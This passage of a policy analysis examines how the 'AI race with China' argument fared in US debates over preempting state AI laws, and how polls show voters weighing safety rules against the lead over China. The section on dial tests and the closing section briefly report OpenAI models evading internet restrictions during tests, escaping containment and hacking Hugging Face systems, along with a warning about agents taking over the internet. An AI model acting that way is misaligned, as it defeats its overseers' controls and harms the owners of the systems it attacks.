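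| A reason to adopt American AI standards | Cantwell (Democrat), Young (Republican) |
| A reason to restrict Chinese AI or American investment in it | Rosen (Democrat), Sullivan (Republican) |
| A rival, with no argument about rules | Schmitt (Republican), Hickenlooper (Democrat) |
| A cause of lost jobs | None |

Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming called the state proposals burdensome, said the American lead had shrunk to about six months, and asked Altman what a patchwork of state rules would do. He said it would be "quite bad". When Cruz asked how a European-style approval process would affect the race, Altman said it would be "disastrous" because people would turn to a better product from somewhere else.

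Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, used the same rivalry to argue for standards, which she compared to the shared protocols that helped the internet grow quickly. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican whose remarks the transcript prints under Cruz's name, suggested that other countries would write their own standards without consulting the United States if it adopted none. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said this had already happened with privacy. Europe passed privacy laws, Congress did not, and most large American companies now follow the European rules at home. The standards under discussion were mostly technical and voluntary, so these senators were asking for something weaker than safety regulation.

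Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, came closer to asking for binding rules. He spoke of a competitor without naming China and said, "there is a race, but we need to understand what we're racing for." He meant American values, and he thought some guardrails were part of them. Altman agreed with him that self-regulation was not enough.

No senator blamed China for lost jobs. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, reminded Altman of telling him that AI could affect more than 70 percent of jobs, and asked how the industry would help. He did not blame any foreign country. Bernie Moreno, who later introduced the bill to tax payments for work done abroad, asked about power plants, children and digital currency, and did not mention China or foreign workers.

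The count covers one hearing, whose title encouraged talk of a race. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for Congress as a whole, so it is unknown how typical these senators were.

### How the ten-year bar failed

On May 22, 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 for Trump's budget bill, which included the bar on state AI laws. Members never voted on the bar separately. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known the provision was in the bill and would have voted no if she had, which would have been enough to defeat the bill. The vote is therefore weak evidence that the China argument had persuaded anybody.

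Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with little effect on federal spending or revenue, so Cruz's committee tied the ban on state AI laws to federal funding. Under the text it released on June 5, states that enforced AI laws would lose access to $500 million in new broadband funding. Cantwell said the revised June 25 text still held the broadband program's full $42 billion "hostage", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

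The opposition was unusually broad, including 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and groups from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. On June 18, Cantwell and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, denounced the ban alongside one Republican and one Democratic attorney general, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025). Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect singers from AI copies of their voices.

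The Markup (2025) reported that the Republicans who broke with their party objected mainly that the bar would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs, and infringe on the rights of state governments. Their worry that AI would take jobs made them want to keep state rules, which reverses the expected link between lost work and the AI race.

Blackburn and Cruz then agreed on a compromise that cut the bar from ten years to five and exempted some state laws. Blackburn had objected that the original would undermine protections for children and for consumers' privacy, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Critics pointed out that the exemptions would not protect a law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In remarks published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Cantwell called the deal "Section 230 on steroids", after the law that shields online platforms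 from liability for what their users post. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, citing problems with its language, and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the bar.

Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the bar on state AI laws from the budget bill. The only vote to keep it came from Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the whole bill. Even Cruz voted for removal, so the result overstates how many senators had opposed the bar from the start. The later vote on the budget bill better explains why the bar failed. The bill passed 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie (Congressional Record, 2025). With a margin that thin, a few determined Republicans could threaten the entire bill, and party leaders had little reason to risk it for this provision.

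Cruz brought up China again when he conceded defeat. According to PBS, he listed it among those who "hated the moratorium", along with California's governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", but left out the many Republican state officials who had opposed him. He was presenting China as a rival that benefits from American rules, and so as a reason to avoid them. Blackburn answered that Congress had failed to protect children online or secure copyright, and that the states had acted instead. She made no argument about China in the exchange as MarketBeat reported it. After the vote, Cantwell said Congress could now write a framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership in AI while still protecting consumers". She treated leadership and rules as compatible and did not name China.

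Few of the bar's opponents denied that there was a race. MarketBeat described conservatives as wanting to win it but disagreeing about how, and many of them distrusted the technology companies over their treatment of conservative speech during the pandemic. The China argument failed because enough senators cared more about something else, not because anyone refuted it.

### California, New York and the executive order

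In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models for safety before release. A website opposing the bill, funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, he gave a different reason, saying that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. At the 2025 hearing, Cruz described the bill as "overwhelmingly defeated", although both houses had passed it by wide margins.

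Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025, three months after the Senate removed the federal bar. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require companies to test models before release. Anthropic supported the bill.

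Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. In November Trump urged Congress to pass a single federal standard, warning that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race". House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but gave up in early December.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. He wrote that the country was in a race with "adversaries" and that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The order cites foreign rivals as a reason to avoid regulation but does not accuse them of taking jobs. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. It also asked for draft legislation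 for Congress that would leave state child-safety laws alone. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order's immediate effect was to threaten states with lawsuits and lost funding.

Later that month, New York Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. She had first negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The companies had lobbied for a weaker law, and Hochul wanted the two states' rules to match, so the cuts cannot be attributed to the China argument alone.

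Both states passed safety rules while President Trump and the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee were saying that such rules would help China. But Democrats control both states and had reasons unrelated to AI to defy Trump. The Republican governors who fought the bar on state AI laws are stronger evidence, because they were resisting their own party.

### What Congress has offered in exchange for preemption

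In 2026 the debate in Congress shifted from whether to override state AI laws to what the public should get in return. On June 4 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that it would write existing federal AI programs into law.

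House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, even though Trahan helped write it, and labor unions and consumer groups also opposed it. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, legally requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also override state AI laws.

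| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | New duties for AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Ten-year bar | None |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Five-year bar with exemptions | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Audits twice a year |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Override | Duty of care; government may block unsafe models |

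The offers have grown because state laws give supporters of safety rules something to trade. If Congress offered to apply California's reporting rules nationwide and forbid the states to go further, safety advocates would gain little, because the big developers already have to meet those rules in California, and would lose the chance of a stricter law later. They should therefore hold out for something stronger than any state has passed. The companies would make concessions to prevent future state laws. A deal is possible only if the companies fear those laws more than the federal rules on offer, and every new state law makes that more likely.

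None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. In September, both chambers had dozens of other AI bills before them, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The White House had meanwhile turned to voluntary commitments, signing an accord with the companies that month.

### Testing Abiri's argument

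In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri calls the case for racing without rules the "Regulation Sacrifice". On this view, governments should accept risks to privacy and safety for now, win a lasting lead, and write the rules later from a position of strength. Abiri argues that once officials equate leadership in AI with national security, a policy choice with several reasonable answers starts to look like a question of national survival, and leniency seems the only patriotic answer. This creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation".

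Much of Abiri's evidence is statements by companies and officials, such as OpenAI's complaint about a patchwork of state laws. Google asked the federal government to preempt state laws on the most advanced models, and Anthropic, which later supported SB 53, asked it to remove regulatory barriers to using AI quickly. These statements cannot show how often the argument changes a vote.

The ten-year bar was close to an ideal test of how hard the argument is to resist. Leaders of both parties accepted that there was a race. Cruz, the bar's main Senate sponsor, chaired the committee responsible for it and had put it in a bill his party badly wanted to pass. The bar still failed. Abiri acknowledges in a footnote that Congress did not enact it, but treats it as the high point of the trend rather than as evidence against the theory. The failure also runs against what Samm Sacks, a China specialist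 at the think tank New America, told Transformer was an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

The failure of preemption in Congress does not prove that race framing is harmless, because it is much easier to stop a bill in Congress than to pass one. That worked against Cruz in 2025, when he needed a majority for preemption, and it also works against supporters of a federal safety law. The China argument might not win enough votes to ban state rules but still help block a federal rule.

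Framing AI as a race with China could also lead lawmakers to abandon strong rules before any vote. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed licensing the developers of powerful AI. At the May 2025 hearing, Schatz said he didn't think anyone on the committee, even on the Democratic side, was proposing European-style approval before release. Fear of China may have narrowed the debate, although Republican control of Congress would also have made such proposals look hopeless. The debate had widened again sixteen months later, when senators were negotiating a power to block unsafe models.

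Altman is the closest example of someone who dropped support for AI regulation because of China. In 2023 he told senators that the government should license powerful models, but by 2025 he was calling approval requirements disastrous. He told Schatz that as he learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid that policy "could go too far". But he runs a company that such rules would bind, so he could have changed his mind for commercial reasons. There is no well-documented case of a legislator who favored a specific safety rule and dropped it because of China. Blackburn changed her position twice in a few days, but over child protection and the wording of the compromise, not China.

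Some people who worry about China also want rules for AI. In June 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, cited China as a reason for Congress to pass AI legislation, warning that the Chinese Communist Party "could leap ahead" and set the rules for AI. But the roadmap he and three colleagues published the following year was firmer about research money than about regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has warned Congress that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries, yet in June 2025 he publicly opposed the proposed ten-year bar on state AI laws as too blunt.

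Abiri also finds a version of the Regulation Sacrifice in Beijing. China's draft rules for generative AI would have required companies to get a license, and the final version of July 2023 dropped most of that requirement. Abiri is cautious about the motive, which outsiders have to infer from public statements and successive drafts. The final rules still require security assessments and filings on algorithms, and they control what the systems may generate. American supporters of the bar were therefore citing competition with a country that imposed more binding duties on its AI companies than the United States did. Some of China's rules serve censorship, so they aren't a model for safety policy, but they show that a government can regulate AI even when it believes it is in a technological contest.

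### Party division, lobbying and a longer record of failure

The weaker federal bills stalled largely because the parties disagreed. Cantwell told the 2025 hearing that the committee had approved seven AI bills the year before, including one on standards that she wrote with Young. They stalled in the last weeks of the session, and she blamed Cruz for not being ready to negotiate. Cruz compared federal guidance on best practices to something out of Orwell, and he objected as much to the Biden administration and Europe as to anything China might gain. The parties did agree on the narrower problem of sexual images published without consent. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, wrote the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove such images, including AI fakes. Trump signed it eleven days after the "Winning the AI Race" hearing. The race did not stop Congress from regulating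 what people do with AI, but the act does not regulate how companies build new models.

Lobbying is harder to separate from race framing, because lobbyists use that framing. Transformer describes advertisements by the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded group whose chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". Leading the Future, a political fund launched in 2025 by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. The fund said it would oppose policies that help China gain superiority in AI. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

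The companies would have objected to state rules even without competition from China. Altman's complaint about complying with 50 sets of regulations would apply equally to insurance or trucking, and Michael Intrator, who runs the data-center company CoreWeave, told the hearing that a state's rules could trap an investment he had already made there. Competition with China lets the companies describe a business cost as a cost to the country. It can also make supporting regulation riskier for politicians. In spring 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI rules, American Edge's chief executive said that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Sanders kept calling for rules. Some of his more cautious colleagues may have been deterred, but researchers cannot count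 bills that were never introduced.

Congress has also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, and fear of losing an AI race had little to do with it. A bipartisan privacy bill stalled in 2022, partly because Californians did not want a weaker federal law to override their own. Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican who has long worked on the issue, told Altman at the 2025 hearing that senators took it seriously but "just don't have any success in finding the conclusions". The AI bills have run into the same dispute over whether federal law should override state law, and they might well have stalled even if nobody had mentioned China.

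## What polls and message tests show when voters weigh China against safety rules

Politicians who say that AI rules would help China may be speaking for their voters or trying to persuade them. They were not speaking for most voters on a proposal to bar states from regulating AI. In June 2026, only 16 percent of likely voters supported such a bar, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Half would let states act until Congress passes a law, and another 20 percent would let them set their own rules indefinitely. Among Republicans, only 20 percent favored a bar. A year earlier, 99 senators had voted to remove one from the budget bill.

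People might answer differently if they had to weigh safety rules against losing to China. Pollsters have asked voters about that choice in several ways, and a few have tested whether hearing about China changes how people answer.

### How much Americans want to lead

Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI, but fewer than half feel strongly about it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) covers the same June survey of 3,488 adults in which 71 percent expected AI to reduce jobs. The survey asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, without mentioning a rival country or any tradeoff. Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too important or not important at all.

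The groups that cared most were Republicans (54 percent, compared with 34 percent of Democrats), men (50 percent, compared with 36 percent of women) and people aged 65 and over (56 percent, compared with 26 percent of those under 30).

Thirty-six percent of people thought China was ahead in AI, and 12 percent thought the United States was. Another 18 percent called the two about equal, and a third were not sure. By the measure Abiri uses, the American lead had narrowed to 2 percent but not disappeared, so many of those who put China ahead were probably mistaken. A warning that regulation will cost the country its lead means little to someone who thinks the lead is already gone, but the same person might oppose rules in order to catch up.

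Competing with China also matters to fewer people than other goals for AI do. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Respondents rated each goal separately, so the poll shows which goals matter to more people but not which they would give up.

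In the same poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast (76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans), while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) had found 57 percent who thought it was too fast and 2 percent who thought it was too slow.

### Choosing between safety rules and the lead

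In the mildest version of the trade-off, safety rules only slow AI development. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 86 percent of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Thirty percent said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent said they should slow down. In an earlier Gallup survey, reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and 9 percent put speed first.

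These questions ask people to accept slower development but not losing the race to China, so someone could support a delay while assuming that the United States would stay ahead.

Another polling firm, Change Research, asked 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026, to choose directly between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose the rules. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, though by a smaller margin than among Democrats or independents. Swartz, who works for the firm, gives no percentages for the choice, so the size of the majority is unclear.

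The firm had found much the same in March 2025, when it asked 2,299 voters about making American companies less competitive globally. A majority in that survey also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China's AI development. Voters wanted both the lead and the rules, and mostly chose the rules when they had to pick. A third survey, of 1,741 voters in February 2026, did not ask about China but helps explain the choice. Seventy percent expected AI to change their lives somewhat or a lot within five years, and more of them expected the change to be bad than good.

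In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China and a careful approach that manages the risks of AI. Eight in ten chose the careful approach (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In October 2026, the Republican polling firm Inquire asked likely voters in Iowa and Ohio whether the country should pass reasonable safety measures even if it is not always first in the global AI race. Two-thirds in each state said yes (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*).

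| Poll | What people might have to give up | Chose rules or caution | Chose speed or innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Faster development | 86% | 9% |
| Gallup | Faster development | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
| Inquire, Iowa, October 2026 | Always being first | 67% | 24% |
| Inquire, Ohio, October 2026 | Always being first | 67% | 26% |

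Voters favor caution every time, but by a much smaller margin in Iowa and Ohio than in the Quinnipiac poll. The difference may come partly from Inquire's question, which explicitly mentioned losing first place, and partly from its sample of likely voters in two states that lean Republican.

None of these questions specifies a particular rule or how far behind China the country would fall. People who would accept being second by a month might not accept being second by five years. Supporters of the dominance doctrine would say the gap matters because even a small lead could become permanent. These polls do not test whether respondents who believed that would answer differently.

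A conjoint experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, avoids some wording problems. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked them to pick one from each pair. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either the government or companies in charge, and operated either nationally or internationally.

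People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. This understates the preference for safety, because many pairs must have shared the same aim, so the aim could not have affected the choice. If Lundgren and Tallberg's software drew each proposal's aim separately, half the pairs would have matched, and safety would have won about 62 percent of the others. That is still a smaller majority than in most of the polls. The experiment varied several features at once and gave neither side a flattering label such as "careful".

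Americans were among those who preferred safety most strongly. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but that result could be due to chance. People in five countries favored international over national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. The proposals did not mention China as a rival, so the experiment shows that Americans value safety above innovation in general, but not whether they would still do so if innovation meant beating China.

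### One public, two headlines

RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, surveyed 2,000 Americans in spring 2025. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and that the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or higher. RAND's answer to whether Americans share the government's view that the country must win the race was "a resounding yes".

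RAND published this in October 2025, and two months later Fox News reported that voters wanted to go slow. Differences between the two questions explain most of the contrast, so it doesn't show that opinion reversed. RAND asked how important leadership was without mentioning a tradeoff, while Fox asked people to choose between leadership and caution. If both samples describe the same public, at least 52 percent of Americans must hold both views, because 72 and 80 percent add up to 152 percent.

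The way pollsters group the answers also matters. RAND counted every rating of 6 or higher as important. Only 44.5 percent chose 9 or 10, close to the 43 percent who chose the top two of the five answers that Pew Research Center offered a year later. Pew could have reported that 77 percent thought leadership at least somewhat important. The two surveys found about the same thing, though RAND's headline suggests much more enthusiasm.

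The Fox question was also slanted. Few people would say they prefer a careless approach, so calling one option careful gives it an advantage. A fairer question might state the drawback of each option, asking people to choose between "require government testing, even if China releases a more powerful system first" and "release systems sooner, even if some have dangerous faults that testing would have caught."

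RAND also found that people who knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important but were no more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND concluded that this worry comes from broader views of China rather than from fears about AI. General distrust of China may therefore explain some of the support for race framing, whatever people think about technology or lost jobs.

### Whether hearing about China changes minds

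The best early experiment comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then at the University of Oxford. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a report published in January 2019, described a survey of 2,000 Americans. All of them read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, assigned at random:

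- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a national security official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase that risk, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the country should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

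The article about staying ahead and the one quoting Hawking did little to change either answer. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27 percent. It also made people more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. Across the full sample, answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, which means many people saw no conflict between competing with China and cooperating with it.

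The experiment probably understates the power of the China argument, because even the comparison group had just read an opening sentence about an arms race. If that sentence had already persuaded the persuadable people, an article repeating the point could add little. Its questions also covered military spending and cooperation, not safety rules, and it took place years before ChatGPT, so it offers limited guidance on what voters would say about a testing law in 2026.

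A poll by the conservative group America's New Majority Project found a larger effect, but its method was weaker. At first, 66 percent of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, and 19 percent preferred policies that allow it. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33 percent chose developing AI as quickly as possible, up 14 points, and 50 percent still chose limits. The poll was posted online by July 2024 without a date or sample size.

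Asking the same people twice is weaker than random assignment because nobody knows how they would have answered the second time without the message. Some people change their answers for no particular reason, which alone tends to shrink a large majority. If 15 percent of the people who gave each answer had switched to one of the others at random, support for speed would have risen from 19 to about 22 percent, because many more people started out favoring limits.

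People who have just considered a threat can also guess which answer the pollster hopes to hear. Others stick to their first answer to avoid seeming inconsistent, which would hide a real change. These errors push the result in opposite directions, and nobody can tell how much of the 14 points they account for. In a randomized version, half the sample would read about China, the other half would read something neutral, and everyone would answer once. Stray changes of mind and the urge to be consistent could not then produce a difference between the groups.

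Even taken at face value, the poll shows the limits of the argument. Forty-three percent agreed that a Chinese Communist Party lead in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home, while 33 percent chose the fastest development. So at least a tenth of the sample thought China's lead was the greater risk but did not choose the fastest development.

Two Fox News polls provide indirect evidence that the argument affects some voters more than others. In May 2026, Fox asked 1,002 registered voters whether AI regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest or promoting innovation, without mentioning China. Eighty percent chose the public interest (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Almost the same share chose caution in December, when the alternative was staying ahead of China. If naming China changed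 many voters' opinions, the December split should have been closer.

The age pattern reversed when Fox's question mentioned China. Voters under 30 were then more likely than those aged 65 and over to choose caution, whereas 66 percent of the younger group and 88 percent of the older group put the public interest first when the question didn't mention China. In the America's New Majority Project poll, too, only 23 percent of the youngest adults saw Chinese leadership in AI as the greater risk. The China argument may work mainly on older voters, who otherwise favor regulation most strongly, but this is only a hint because the two Fox questions differ in other ways.

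In dial tests, participants rate a message moment by moment as they listen, traditionally by turning a dial, and then discuss it. The research firm Engagious ran such tests on four days in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The firm reported in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) that conservatives worried more than liberals about other countries, especially China, getting advanced chips. Some conservative men also feared that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same.

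Most of those men supported a binding international agreement. They objected to one-sided rules but accepted rules that would bind both countries. This seems to conflict with the May Fox poll, in which six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently on AI regulation instead of coordinating with other countries. Both results could hold if Republicans dislike coordination in general but like an agreement that restrains China. Three-quarters of respondents in the America's New Majority Project poll did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep such an agreement, so support for one might depend heavily on how inspectors would check compliance.

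Engagious also changed its argument between rounds. In July, participants heard that Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of catastrophic risks, which conservatives did not find convincing. In August, they heard instead about a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and this persuaded many more conservatives. The proposals the groups heard also included stronger export controls on chips, so the pro-safety message already addressed the worry about China.

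Dial tests show how people react to wording but not how many voters would react the same way. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or who paid for the research. The two rounds also used different scripts and took place weeks apart, so news in the meantime may have caused some of the change.

Newer randomized tests of the China argument are hard to find. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, tested two replies to an argument for building more data centers that included staying competitive with countries like China. In its *Views of AI and data centers*, a reply calling for construction that protects consumers and the environment scored a net 44 points, while one calling for a slowdown or halt scored a net 4. The argument for data centers also promised jobs and economic growth, so the results don't isolate the effect of mentioning China. But the 40-point difference suggests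 that the argument is easier to beat with a proposal to build under rules than with a proposal to slow or stop building.

### Sponsors with a stake

Many of these polls come from organizations that want a particular answer. The AI Policy Institute, which ran the June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters on state laws, advocates "a more cautious path" for AI, according to TIME. In its June 2024 poll of 1,040 people, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the institute described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so some people could have chosen it because they were worried about China.

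In the institute's 2026 report, support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight wordings of the question. Support was highest when respondents chose between mandatory standards and no regulation, with the second option placing all responsibility for illegal activity on the people using AI. That option is unattractive even to someone who dislikes regulation.

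In another pair of questions, 57 percent wanted to ban local data centers when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules. When the alternative came with safety rules and job protections, 38 percent wanted the ban, though the wording of the ban was the same in both questions. A campaigner could use either number, and the institute deserves some credit for reporting both and for publishing the full wording of its questions.

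In March 2026, the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens, released a survey it had commissioned. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported that support for AI guardrails and for copyright protection was more widespread than the belief that it is important for the United States to lead China in technology. The coalition would benefit directly from stronger copyright rules. Comparing support for separate statements also doesn't show which matters more to people who agree with both.

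ITIF, the Washington think tank that earlier complained of complacency about factory jobs, has criticized Blue Rose Research for similar reasons. Its *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objected that the firm had built its March survey on leading questions to test messages for Democrats, but accepted that public anxiety about AI is real.

However, pollsters with different interests also found majority support for safety rules, so sponsors don't explain the basic result. Gallup's partner in the survey where 80 percent wanted to keep safety rules was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group founded by Eric Schmidt that urges the United States to win its technological competition with China. A Democratic firm and a Republican firm jointly run the Fox polls. A Republican pollster owns Inquire, which did not disclose in its memo who paid for the survey. Sponsors probably affect the size of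 the majority more than whether there is one.

### How a minority view can still shape policy

Politicians who put staying ahead of China before safety rules may not lose votes for it, even if most voters disagree with them, because few people vote on AI. In September 2026, a new organization launched by Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and lost his race for Congress, commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. AI ranked last among 13 issues they cared about (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). Bores had good reason to want a higher ranking, so the result is fairly credible.

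A minority can matter more to a candidate than the majority if its members care more about an issue and are more likely to change their vote over it. Suppose 100,000 people vote in a district and divide as Inquire's Ohio respondents did, with 67,000 favoring safety measures and 26,000 putting innovation first. If AI would change the votes of 1% of the first group and 5% of the second, a candidate who sides with the majority gains 670 votes and loses 1,300. Campaign money from AI companies would add to the smaller group's advantage.

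The polls don't show that opponents of regulation care more than supporters do, and Inquire's polling offers some evidence against it. In each state the firm polled, over 70 percent said they would be more likely to vote for a Senate candidate who supported such measures, according to Stanciuc. But asking about a single issue makes it seem decisive. These voters would also consider prices, immigration and party, and most would probably vote as they always do.

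The majority is also divided over who should write the rules. In the December Fox poll, 28 percent wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. So a legislator can vote against any particular bill and still claim to agree with most voters that AI needs careful handling. Neither party has much to lose, since in the AP-NORC poll 39 percent trusted neither to do a good job on AI, and the rest either split almost evenly between the two or trusted both equally.

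Legislators also hear more from the people least inclined to put safety first. All four witnesses at the 2025 Senate hearing on winning the AI race were technology executives. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than others did. Members of Congress, their donors and many of the people they meet belong to that group. A senator who relied on conversations with them could overestimate how much the public favors speed.

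Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws gave the industry what it wanted despite the stated preference of voters in both Republican and Democratic states. This fits the polls, in which about one voter in six supports a bar on state AI laws, though its backers have tried several times to enact one. But it doesn't show that the China argument was the reason for the order, since a president who dislikes regulation and has allies in the industry could have signed it without that argument.

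The argument has more influence than the national figures suggest because the parties differ. Republicans controlled Congress and the White House when the bar on state laws came up, and their voters care more than Democrats about leading in AI. In Inquire's poll, Republicans chose safety measures over fewer regulations by only 50 to 39 percent in Iowa and 56 to 38 percent in Ohio. A Republican senator who warns about China therefore speaks for close to four in ten of the party's voters, which may be enough to survive a primary even if most of the state disagrees.

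## The dispute over slowing AI development in autumn 2026

On September 12, 2026, the heads of the largest American AI companies publicly asked for a slower pace of development. President Trump refused, citing China, which many companies had earlier cited as a reason to avoid rules. On September 29, he and six companies agreed on a list of voluntary safety measures.

### What the company leaders asked for

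Pressure to slow AI development had been building since the summer. In July, 1,134 employees of AI labs signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The same month, OpenAI's models got around internet restrictions during cybersecurity tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*).

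Four days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack showed that a group of AI agents could pursue a goal by means nobody had asked for. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

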